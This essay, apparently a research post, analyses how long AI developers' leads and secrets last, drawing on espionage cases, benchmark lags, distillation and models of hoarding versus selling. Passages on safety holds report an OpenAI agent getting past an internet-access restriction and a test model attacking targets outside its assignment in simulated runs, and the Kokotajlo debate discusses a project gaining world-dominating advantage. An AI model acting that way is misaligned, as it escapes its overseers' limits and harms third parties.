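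In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with technology companies in China. He began in May 2022, and Google noticed only in late 2023. His lawyer argued that documents open to thousands of employees could hardly be secrets. The jury disagreed, but Google's openness with its own staff did make its secrets harder to protect.

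Two xAI lawsuits show that it is harder to stop a rival than an employee. In August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of copying confidential files. A federal judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. In September xAI sued OpenAI itself, claiming that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. The judge dismissed that complaint in February 2026. She found that it described what xAI's former employees did but didn't allege misconduct by OpenAI, and she let xAI try again.

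xAI therefore got quick help against one man, on the strength of accusations that no trial had tested. To win against OpenAI it would need to show that the company had acquired or used the secrets improperly, and most of the evidence for that would be inside OpenAI.

Independent discovery is harder still to prevent, and it ended both cryptographic secrets. Suppose one outside group has a 5% chance each year of finding a hidden method. The secret then has an even chance of lasting about thirteen and a half years. If ten such groups work separately, the chance that all of them fail in a given year is only 60%, and the secret has an even chance of lasting about sixteen months. Real groups read the same papers and buy the same computers, so they may all be stuck for years and then succeed at almost the same time. The MIT team, for example, took its problem from Diffie and Hellman's paper and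 solved it the following year.

This may explain why Bessemer did so much better than GCHQ, since probably few other people were trying to mechanise the production of gold paint. Thousands of well-paid researchers are trying to improve AI models, so any leading project should expect some of them to be working on the same ideas it is keeping secret.

A patent would protect the leader even if a rival discovered the same method independently, which *The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) treats as the situation where a patent helps and secrecy fails. But a patent also publishes the method, and managers in the Yale survey said that its most serious weakness was that rivals could invent around it. A patent would also be of little use to an AI developer that couldn't see how its competitors trained their models.

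### Secrets that nobody counts

Failed secrets often leave no record. Historians rarely write about the many methods that competitors worked out within weeks. A company whose plans are stolen may never find out, or may choose to keep quiet. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied employees' discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff in April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, when the *New York Times* reported it.

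Even a representative sample of the secrets in use today would overstate how long secrets typically last. Suppose companies start 110 secrets every year, of which 100 last one year and 10 last twenty. At any moment, companies would be keeping 100 one-year secrets and 200 twenty-year secrets. Someone who counted them would conclude that two-thirds of secrets last twenty years, when only 9% do.

The historical record also leaves out secrets that are still being kept. Coppersmith wrote about IBM's discovery only after Biham and Shamir had published it, and GCHQ waited until its method was in every web browser. Most secrets that historians can describe in detail no longer matter to their owners. A method that an agency found in 1990 and nobody else has found since won't appear in any list. Renaissance is unusual because its returns make it obvious that it has a secret, even though outsiders don't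 know what it is.

Nobody knows which of these gaps is larger, so averaging the famous cases would be a mistake. The Yale survey is a better guide to ordinary secrets because it asked managers about typical inventions in their industry, although they could report only the copying they knew about.

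## How far ahead are today's leading AI developers?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already practise selective secrecy. They buy chips and data from outsiders and sell access to their models, but keep most of their training methods secret. If trade destroys leads, theirs should be short, and by most measurements they are. Followers with far less money trail them by about two to seven months, compared with the one to four years the Yale survey suggested for a major industrial process.

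### Turning scores into months

Most measurements compare closed models, which outsiders can use only through a service, with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so people often treat the gap between closed and open-weight models as a gap between countries, though some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open.

The usual way to measure a lead is to find when the leaders first reached a follower's score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scores 151.6 on the index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5, had come out 153 days earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind at release.

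But both scores are estimates, and Kimi K2.6's true score could plausibly be anywhere from 148 to 159. Epoch AI allowed for this by resampling the test results many times and recalculating the index each time. It counted an open model as having matched an earlier closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples. By this measure, the lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026. It averaged six months when Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher score outright.

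The 5% rule favors the follower, so six months is probably the better estimate. A rough calculation supports it. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, gaining 8 points takes a little over six months.

The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different index and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the model it had matched had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until a better follower comes out, so measuring it on release day gives the smallest figure.

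All of these lags are backward-looking. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 contrasts backward-looking lags with the forward-looking gap, which is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's current level. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Nobody will know the forward-looking gap until an open model reaches 368.

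### Which test, and who has practised for it

Comparing raw scores is even less reliable. Kimi K3.1 Pro is 8% below Fable 5.2 on Raschka's index, but 28% below it on another index from the same company (47 against 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*). The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%". That figure seems to be a 39-point difference divided by a rating of about 1,464, on a scale that works like chess ratings. The zero on such a scale is arbitrary, so the percentage means very little. A 39-point difference means people comparing two answers would prefer the American model's about 56% of the time.

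Measuring in months avoids this problem, but the lag still varies with the skill. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two Chinese models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in the simulation as a model almost seven months older. The institute treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. In 2025 it had measured gaps of six to ten months.

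In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that open models were also about seven months behind at working out from photographs how to assemble IKEA furniture.

| Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, many tests (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
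| Chinese and American models, many tests (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open and closed models, cybersecurity (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Amazon Ergo, the best American open model (Raschka) | December 2026 | 6 months |

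Followers' models may look closer to the leaders than they are if their training has prepared them for the specific test. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the leading models answer two more correctly each month. A follower's model can solve 60, but the answers to ten others were in its training data, so it scores 70. It looks five months closer to the leaders than it is. This can happen without cheating, because popular test questions spread across the web. Epoch AI says that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on tests with private questions, and thinks the developers of open models may be tuning them harder to public tests.

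Distillation can have the same effect even if no test questions leak, because a developer that wants good publicity will sample another model's outputs for the skills that well-known tests measure.

These lags also don't reflect price, and followers' models are often cheaper. The leader may therefore have no advantage with customers who don't need the best model. The AI Security Institute estimated that one long run of its attack simulation cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the older closed models it resembled.

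### Seven weeks at the top

The leading developers are closer to each other than to the followers. OpenAI's GPT-4 held first place on Epoch AI's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Another model overtook it in February 2024. Since then, the top place has changed hands 17 times, with a median stay of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published in mid-2026. OpenAI's o1 stayed on top the longest in that period, for a little over three months.

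These numbers are for individual models, so they exaggerate how often companies lose the lead. For instance, GPT-5.5 Pro overtook GPT-5.4 Pro after exactly seven weeks, but OpenAI made both. The margins are also small. Those two models were 1.6 points apart on Epoch AI's index, and each score's uncertainty range was more than 10 points wide.

A leading model takes months to build, so a company that takes the lead seven weeks after a rival's release must have done most of the work before it could study the rival's product. Copying through customer access can't explain much of the rapid turnover in the lead. The companies may have learned from each other earlier, through staff moves and papers, or they may have been pursuing the same ideas all along.

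### What the public hasn't seen

A comparison of released models leaves out systems that developers use only in-house. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, for example, appears in Epoch AI's data as "unreleased" and has no score on the index.

Some of these delays are well documented. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. It announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, but customers had to wait until 16 April 2025. DeepSeek released R1 in between. Suddenly everyone was saying that China had caught up, as 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* recalls. R1 had roughly matched o1, but OpenAI had already demonstrated something better. (The o3 that customers eventually got wasn't the same version, so the four-month delay is approximate.)

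In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), partner organisations had already been using it to find and fix software bugs before any public release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June. If Fable 5 had similar abilities, the partners got them at least two months before everyone else, and Anthropic's own staff had them for longer.

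Two more cases came from OpenAI that autumn. In early October it published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. The same model had produced a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, that OpenAI claimed in September, so OpenAI had been using the model for at least a month. The manuscripts don't show how large OpenAI's overall lead was, because a model can be far ahead in mathematics and ordinary at other things. OpenAI had also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. By early December, thezvi's *AI #197* was calling GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model.

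Leaders and followers both hold models back before release, so the true lag exceeds the public lag only by the difference between their delays. If the leader waits three months before releasing a model and the follower waits one, the true lag is two months longer than the public one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also adds two months to the public lag, on the grounds that American labs often keep their best models in-house for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out.

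Two months is a plausible typical delay between finishing a model and releasing it, even though GPT-4's was seven, because the documented delays are mostly famous ones and a lab has little reason to announce that it released a model three weeks after finishing it. Adding two months to the public lags of four to seven months gives a lead of six to nine months. That seems a reasonable guess for the gap between what the best American and Chinese labs have in-house, though a single unusual model could make it much larger for a while.

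### How much less compute does a follower need?

Followers usually have far fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power, or compute, as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Followers can still catch up because the compute needed to reach a given level of capability keeps falling. Estimates of how fast it falls differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

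In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) examined more than 200 results from models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. This rate covers improvements in training methods across the whole field. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the rate had risen to about fourfold a year, referring to how quickly developers improve their own methods.

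In a quick analysis from December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher estimated how much less compute later models needed to match a capability that someone else had already reached. His estimate includes everything a follower gains by coming second, such as copied answers, better public data and knowing which approach works.

The difference matters for predicting a lag. Suppose a follower has a sixteenth of the leader's compute, and its own compute grows 4.5-fold a year, about as fast as the largest training runs grew in the years to 2024. If the compute needed for a given result also falls 2.8-fold a year, the follower's effective compute grows 12.6-fold a year. It will then take about 13 months to reach the leader's present level, because

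log 16 / log 12.6 ≈ 1.09 years

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Halving time | Time to make up a sixteenfold shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 8 months | 13 months |
| 4-fold (Amodei) | 6 months | 11.5 months |
| 60-fold (Scher) | 2 months | 6 months |

Scher's rate gives the lag closest to the measured ones, but the match isn't independent confirmation of the rate. He calculated it from models that had already caught up, so a short lag and a high rate are almost the same observation. His rate is also weak evidence of how fast a leader improves, because a leader has to find a method before anyone knows that it works and can't copy from somebody further ahead.

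### Is trade responsible?

ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, that might indicate how much followers gain from leaders. IFP put the top American labs' compute at about 16 times that of the Chinese labs and calculated that this alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated, relying partly on DeepSeek's experiments with R1, that distillation recovers about six and a half of those months, which would leave a lead of six or seven months.

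This is the most direct attempt so far to attribute catch-up to a cause, but it has weaknesses. The R1 experiments may overstate what a customer can extract from a closed service, because DeepSeek was copying its own model. If distillation accounts for the whole difference, then hiring, published papers and the followers' own inventions contributed nothing. ChinaTalk suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger than six and a half months, because a follower can also wait until last year's training datasets become cheap.

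The result also depends heavily on how one counts compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered a case in which America has five times China's compute and still expected a lag of only three to six months. By the arithmetic above, a fivefold advantage gives a lead of between seven and eight months. That is barely more than the measured lag, so there would be little catch-up to attribute to copying. The two ratios differ partly because the fivefold ratio compares countries, whose chips are spread over many companies, while the other compares top labs.

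Even the 13-month figure is based on the assumption that a follower's methods improve as fast as everyone else's. A follower keeps up partly by reading papers and hiring people who have worked elsewhere. Without any outside ideas, it would presumably be further behind.

Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, argues that stopping distillation and closing loopholes in American export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

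Better evidence would come from cases where one channel changes and the others don't, such as a change in release delays. Suppose American developers start holding each model back for three extra months. Followers that depend on copying released models will also be three months later, so the public lag will stay the same. Followers that make progress independently will stay on schedule, so the public lag will shrink by three months. To run this test, researchers would need to know when developers finished their models, which companies seldom announce.

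Another comparison uses skills that leaders don't readily sell. American services refuse many requests to write attack software, so a rival can't easily collect examples. If copying matters a great deal, followers should be further behind on attack software than on ordinary programming. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese labs have copied most in programming and are closest there. When British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, and The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason. Both points fit the prediction, but Chinese labs may work harder on programming because more customers pay for it. The lag of four to seven months on the AI Security Institute's cyber tasks is also no longer than the general lag by Epoch AI's stricter rule.

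Measuring the effect of staff moves requires a different comparison. Meta hired heavily from its rivals in the summer of 2025, and in April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as a Claude model released two months earlier. But Meta could also buy as many chips as it could afford, so hiring alone doesn't explain its progress. Amazon recruits from the same American labour market and has plenty of chips, yet its Ergo model was six months behind. A more careful study could check whether a company improves most at whatever its new employees worked on before. The same approach would work for papers, by comparing how quickly rivals match published and secret methods.

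In October 2026, Anthropic tightened its defences against distillation. At about the same time, the US government restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese developers' lag might grow to as much as nine months, but either change could explain a longer lag. Zhipu had reportedly already delayed its releases because it was short of chips.

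ByteDance could help to separate the effect of chips from the effect of losing copied data, since it reportedly bars its researchers from distilling rivals' models. If ByteDance falls behind as much as the other Chinese developers, chips are the more likely cause. If only the others fall behind, the loss of copied data is more likely. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out too soon to show either effect. It was closer to the frontier at its release than Kimi K3 had been, but Moonshot had probably collected most of the model's training data before the new defences were in place.

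## Would a leading project choose to withhold its best technology?

A leading project could protect its best model from distillation by hoarding it, which means using it only in-house instead of selling or licensing it. This gives rivals nothing new to copy, but the project also gives up revenue it could have spent on chips. The reader who made the Google reply in 2008 thought a firm could easily absorb this loss. Others have since argued that it would be crippling.

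### The exchange under Kokotajlo's post

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that a single AI project might become able to take over the world even if AI progress is gradual and spread over many projects. Decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. In Kokotajlo's model, each project discovers innovations and either publishes them or keeps them secret. If the world has published 100 innovations, the leader has kept ten secret, and the runner-up has kept six, then the leader can use 110 and the runner-up 106. The leader is ahead even though it has discovered far less than everyone else combined.

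Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" as progress sped up, and to live on money from investors, parent companies or governments. He pointed out that DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had never made a profit and was losing something like a billion dollars a year. (DeepMind's accounts show a loss of about £470 million for 2018, so the true figure was probably nearer $600 million.)

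Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, raised the main objection in the comments, which was that Kokotajlo's model left out trade in private innovations. Companies routinely use each other's secrets by buying products that contain them, and a project that sells nothing has less money to buy them with. He thought AI labs could do without customers in 2019 because they didn't yet make anything of much value. Once they did, the projects that traded would be "radically faster" than those that used their technology only in-house. He expected this to be true even if nobody had any secrets, because every project would still need physical capital.

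Kokotajlo replied that this was true only in the long run. A project that hoarded its technology could buy whatever it needed until its money ran out, which, judging from experience, could take years. Investors would gladly fund a project that seemed close to human-level AI, and governments might too. He added that militaries routinely hoard technology.

Another commenter, the cryptographer Wei Dai, persuaded Kokotajlo to change his view in part. Dai argued that if AI research made the economy grow as fast as Kokotajlo was assuming, the research might absorb a tenth of the world's output, and even Google couldn't invest that much without earning some of it back quickly. Kokotajlo agreed that in such a boom, the people rich enough to fund a project one year would be poor compared with those funding its competitors the next. He then suggested that a government might withhold the technology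 instead, since taxes would let its budget grow with the economy.

Dai also suggested the compromise of selling AI services but never the software itself, as Google does with its search engine. This is selective secrecy, and Kokotajlo liked it. But it works less well for AI models than for search, because competitors can distill a model by training their own on its outputs. Christiano explicitly set leaks and spying aside when he argued that selling lets a project grow faster, so his argument doesn't establish how much leakage a seller can tolerate.

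Kokotajlo mentions in his post that people often cite Christiano for the view that nobody could pull far ahead. But in the comments, Christiano accepted that a major world power might do so and eventually "win a war handily". Kokotajlo quoted this in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021) and concluded that Christiano's doubts were about smaller entities such as corporations.

The review also lists lost sales among the things that could shorten a lead. Kokotajlo lists advantages of being in front. A project known to be the leader attracts staff and investors, and one with many users can learn from their data. Both are easier for a project that sells its best work. He also mentions lobbying for rules that hold back competitors, which a project could do whether it sells or hoards its best work. The only advantage on his list that favours hoarding is that it keeps others from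 using the project's ideas.

### How much would selling have to earn?

Suppose a project would be eight months ahead of its rivals if it withheld its best model. If it sold the model, it could afford a third more compute, but its rivals would learn enough to be only six months behind. The extra compute would speed up the project's progress, so the six-month lead might be worth more than the eight-month one. To compare them, we can multiply each lead by the project's speed relative to its speed without the extra compute, which expresses both in months of progress at the slower pace.

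If progress is proportional to compute, selling leaves the project's lead unchanged, because a third more compute lets it make eight months of progress in six months (1.33 × 6 = 8). But if progress follows the square root of compute, the project needs four times as many chips to go twice as fast, and a third more compute makes it only 15% faster. Its lead then falls to 6.9 months of progress, so it would do better to withhold the model.

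| Policy | Lead if progress is proportional to compute | Lead if progress follows the square root of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 8 | 8 |
| Sell, and gain a third more compute | 8 | 6.9 |
| Sell, and gain 78% more | 10.7 | 8 |
| Sell, and double compute | 12 | 8.5 |
| Sell, and triple compute | 18 | 10.4 |

With square-root progress, selling the best model has to bring in 78% more compute to maintain the developer's lead. Better protection against copying lowers this figure. If selling cut the lag only to seven months, a third more compute would give the seller a lead of 8.1 months. So a developer that finds a good defence against distillation has more reason to sell its best model.

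"Compute" here means the chips left over for research. Customers also use chips, and in a shortage the project may be unable to buy more at any price. If it has to give customers 30% of the chips it already owns, selling both slows its research and cuts the lag. With square-root progress, its lead falls to 5.

A project might also care more about time than about how far ahead it is. For example, it might want as long as possible to test a dangerous model before anyone else builds one. Selling reduces that time from eight months to six, no matter how many chips the revenue buys.

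### Where the money came from in 2026

Christiano's prediction that valuable technology would bring AI projects to market has held up well so far. Reuters, citing one unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026. Axios, also citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's was close to $70 billion. That same week, OpenAI was hoping to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Reuters.

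If these figures are right, OpenAI's annual revenue was more than twice the amount it was seeking from investors. Some of that revenue has to cover the cost of serving customers, so sales may not have paid for most of OpenAI's research. But if sales paid for even half, giving them up would halve the research budget. According to the table, a project in that position should sell whether progress is proportional to compute or to its square root.

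Kokotajlo was also right that investors will fund a project with nothing to sell. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and said it would release no product before superintelligence. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, but OpenAI would take in that much in about sixteen days at the rate Axios reported.

A project with a rich parent company can more easily withhold its best technology, because the parent has other things to sell. Alphabet planned capital spending of $195–205 billion for 2026, and it earns most of its money from advertising. It could keep its best model in-house for a year without running out of funds, though it would lose cloud customers and have to explain the loss to shareholders. DeepMind was in much the same position in 2019, when it could operate without customers of its own because Google had so many.

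### Selling the second-best

A leading project could also keep its best technology and sell its second-best. Kokotajlo and Davidson discussed this option in 2025, in the comments under Davidson's essay for Forethought. Kokotajlo expected that a company with superhuman AI would do this, and that its second-best systems would still be much better than anything its rivals could offer. The company would spend the proceeds on raw materials and labour, and use these to build the industrial technology it was keeping for itself. Once it had built enough, it would no longer need the money.

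A project can copy the first part of this plan just by releasing its models late. The delay adds to its in-house lead. If rivals stay six months behind whatever it sells, its customers still get a model nobody else can match for six months.

The plan works only for a project well ahead of every competitor. In 2026 the top place on Epoch AI's index changed hands about every seven weeks, so a developer that held back each model for three months would often have released it after a rival was already selling a better one. Customers would have had little reason to wait. A developer may therefore have to sell its best model quickly until it has a large lead, even though it hopes to gain that lead by waiting.

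### When a rival will sell anyway

Competition also makes it harder for a whole country to hoard its best technology. Davidson, writing for Forethought, imagines American companies whose AI can do any mental work. This work is worth much more when combined with factories, raw materials and physical labor, most of which are in other countries. An American system might teach workers in a German factory to build robots with the machines they already have. Whoever took the profit, the robots would be in Germany and could build the next generation there. Knowledge of how to make them would be very hard to contain.

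Suppose a German manufacturer offers $10 billion for this help, and the knowledge that spreads as a result will eventually cost American AI companies $12 billion. If there is only one such company, it refuses. If there are two, and each would bear half the cost, the one that makes the sale gains $10 billion and loses $6 billion, while the other just loses $6 billion. Each would therefore rather be the seller, and they undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of helping. The manufacturer gets its robots cheaply, and each AI company ends up about $6 billion worse off.

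Davidson thinks the American government could prevent this only by blocking many profitable sales. Blocking them would reduce the AI companies' revenue and might shift business to Chinese competitors. He also asks whether American companies could keep control in other ways, such as telling their AI systems not to help foreign firms copy new technology or buying the foreign factories, but he leaves both questions open.

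Davidson argues that a company is better coordinated than a country, so it is more likely to make only the trades that help it pull ahead. For example, it could agree to design medicines for a customer but refuse to design chips. But refusing achieves little if the customer can get the same help elsewhere. When Davidson considers whether one company could outgrow the rest of the world, he assumes that it first gains a monopoly on frontier AI. He thinks the whole scenario is plausible but unlikely.

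Even a monopolist might sell to its own country's competitors. In the comments, Davidson distinguished two kinds of AI company. If a company uses its AI to invent new products itself, it has good reason to stop German customers from using that AI to copy them. If it only sells AI to American manufacturers, which own whatever they invent with it, it can sell the same AI to German manufacturers and earn money from both, even though this hurts the American manufacturers. OpenAI and Anthropic are currently mostly the second kind, since they earn their money by selling access.

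Davidson also expected some suppliers to charge heavily for their help, and his main example was the chip-equipment maker ASML. A leading AI project would want to combine its AI with ASML's experience, so ASML could insist on a large share of the profits. If the leader refused, ASML could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought a leader with superhuman AI would find a way around this, perhaps by buying ASML, hiring away its staff, paying its suppliers to switch sides, or hacking its computers. But the Dutch government can block takeovers of companies with sensitive technology, and theft would give every other supplier a reason to stop dealing with the leader.

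### Safety or advantage?

Developers that have held models back have usually given safety as the reason. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework. OpenAI limited Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers, Axios reported. Two days after the announcement, OpenAI began selling a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests.

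There is independent evidence that the danger is real. The AI Security Institute tested an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web reported that the model attacked targets outside its assignment through their software suppliers in 29.2% of simulated runs. An earlier OpenAI model did this in 6.3% of runs.

A developer worried about attacks would withhold hacking skills and sell everything else. One that wanted to extend its lead would withhold whatever helped most with AI research and keep using it in-house. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra look more like a precaution against attacks, because the company put ordinary programming and research help on sale. OpenAI also announced in September that it was pausing training and tool use for its most capable models, after one of its agents got past a restriction on internet access. Hoarding makes little sense as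 a motive for such a pause, because it slows the developer's own work.

A developer that withholds a model for safety but keeps using it in-house gets the same protection from distillation as one that withholds it to keep its lead. Developers therefore have an obvious reason to cite safety, the more respectable motive, whatever their actual one. They don't always do so. OpenAI openly cited competitive advantage when it hid o1's reasoning. The clearest attempt to withhold research help was Anthropic's plan to interfere silently with some requests, which it dropped after researchers protested.

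A model that stayed in-house after its developer had dealt with the danger would be better evidence of hoarding. Outsiders would struggle to recognise this, because the developer usually decides when its safeguards are good enough. An outside evaluator with access to the model could give a second opinion. Without one, we can look at who gets early access. A developer concerned mainly about security should be willing to let competitors use the model to repair their own software.

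### If a leader stopped selling

Investors would probably be the first to object to withholding the best technology. A valuation of $1.4 trillion is about twenty times the revenue that Axios reported for OpenAI, so anyone paying that price expects sales to grow enormously. Sales are also investors' best evidence that the technology works. The project could show them its secret model in private and promise far larger profits later, but more people would learn what was possible with every demonstration. The project might instead keep the model to itself and earn money by using it, as Renaissance does with its trading methods. Rivals would then have much less to study.

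A project that withheld its best technology would lose customers to its competitors. The example above leaves this out because it assumes that rivals stay eight months behind a project that withholds. If the money from those customers let rivals narrow the gap to seven months, the project's lead would be only slightly longer than the 6.9 months it would get from selling under square-root progress.

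Going silent can also reveal that a project has something to hide. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and took this as a sign that they were working on a bomb. He was right, though his letter may not have changed much, because Soviet spies had already reported the British work. An AI company that suddenly turned away millions of customers would be far more conspicuous. If it instead kept selling its old models and released nothing new, its rivals couldn't easily tell whether it was hiding a breakthrough or had run out of ideas.

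Rivals could also refuse to share their own technology with a hoarder. In 2019, Kokotajlo doubted that this would work, because a large coalition has more people who might leak or sell its secrets than a single company does. Christiano answered that the hoarder would still have to pay for other people's technology, and would have less money to do it with. His answer is more convincing for chips than for ideas, because a hoarder can use the ideas in a leaked paper for free but needs physical chips to train a model.

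The American government probably couldn't use competition law to make a company sell its best technology. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that even a monopolist is usually free to refuse to deal with its rivals. The Defense Production Act does allow the president to make companies put government orders first, but it is less clear that he could use it to obtain a model that a company doesn't sell to anyone. The government might also pay for the hoarding, as Kokotajlo suggested, and would then presumably want a say in what the project did with its technology.

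A company that kept selling would attract this attention too. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone could take over the world just by selling good products, because a company that grew large enough would eventually "get nationalized or taxed or copied". Davidson points out that foreign governments could also tax whatever the company's customers produced on their soil. They can also restrict what the company buys, as the Dutch government already does by requiring licences for exports of ASML's advanced machines.

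## Can a lead grow while knowledge leaks?

A project can lose secrets every month and still extend its lead, as long as it makes new discoveries faster than its rivals copy the old ones. The size of its lead depends on both rates.

### Where a leaking lead settles

The RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled two competing economies, a leader and a follower, whose AI can do any work that people do. He wanted to know when an early lead fades and when it grows until the follower can no longer catch up. In his model, the technology gap changes each year by

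*φ* + *λx*Δ*x* + *β*Δ*z*

Δ*x* is the gap between the leader's technology and the follower's on a logarithmic scale, so 0.69 means that the leader's technology is twice as good and 2.3 means that it is ten times as good. *φ* is how much the leader adds to the gap each year through advantages that are set outside the model, such as better research organisations. *λx* is how strongly the gap affects its own growth. When *λx* is negative, the follower closes part of the gap each year, for example by copying the leader. Δ*z* is the gap in deployment, or how widely each economy uses its AI, and *β* is how much wider use improves the leader's technology.

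A negative *λx* is easier to picture as a half-life, the time in which half the gap would close if the leader gained no new advantage. For example, a *λx* of −0.14 means a half-life of about five years. If wider use teaches the leader nothing (*β* = 0) and *φ* stays at 0.2 a year, the leader would get another 22% ahead every year without leaks. With leaks, the gap grows only until the follower copies as much each year as the leader adds, which happens when Δ*x* reaches *φ*/|*λx*|.

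| Half-life of the lead | *λx* | How many times better the leader's technology ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | −0.14 | 4.2 |
| 1 year | −0.69 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | −2.08 | 1.1 |

A project that continues to invent keeps its lead despite leaks, but the lead stays small if knowledge leaks fast. A large lead also takes a long time to build. With a five-year half-life, the leader's technology is only about twice as good as its rivals' after five years and three times as good after ten.

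If the leader's discoveries then come ten times as fast while the half-life stays at one year, its technology ends up nearly 18 times as good instead of 1.3 times. If copying also becomes ten times as fast, the figure returns to 1.3. The size of the lead depends on the ratio between the two speeds, so faster discovery increases the lead only if copying speeds up by a smaller factor.

Sytsma treats *φ* as a head start that lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. After that, leaks close the gap completely unless something else widens it. A constant *φ* better describes a project like Renaissance, which keeps replacing its old secrets with new ones.

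### Learning from use

A lead can also feed itself. People use better AI more widely, and wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI. Sytsma uses *ρ* for the effect of better technology on deployment, and *λz* for the rate at which the follower catches up in deployment. Once the head start is over, and if there is enough hardware for everyone, the gaps widen despite leaks when

*βρ* > *λxλz*

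The left side is the strength of the loop between technology and use, and the right side is the strength of the two kinds of catch-up that work against it.

Suppose *β* and *ρ* are both 0.5 and *λz* is −0.3, so a deployment lead alone would halve in a little over two years. The left side is then 0.25. If the technology lead has a half-life of one year, the right side is 0.21 and the gaps widen. If the half-life is four months, the right side is 0.62 and the gaps close. The two sides are equal at a half-life of about ten months.

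With the one-year half-life, the gap widens very slowly, taking about 17 years to double on the logarithmic scale, because the loop only slightly outpaces the leaks. With the four-month half-life, the two gaps close, but more slowly than the half-life suggests. They eventually halve only about every four years, because the follower copies the technology quickly but the leader's wider use keeps improving it.

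Selling access to its AI would affect both sides of the inequality, because the project would learn from its customers but also give rivals a chance to copy it. If selling cut the half-life from a year to six months in this example, *β* would have to rise from 0.5 to more than 0.83 for the gaps to keep widening. Nobody has measured *β* or *ρ* for AI of this kind, and Sytsma was describing whole economies, so his report is unlikely to contain the right values for a single company.

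When chips are scarce, the loop runs through money instead. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use AI more widely, and this improves the AI and raises its income again. Sytsma finds that, if investment adjusts quickly, this loop widens the gap when

*βμ* > *λx*(*λh* + *μ*)

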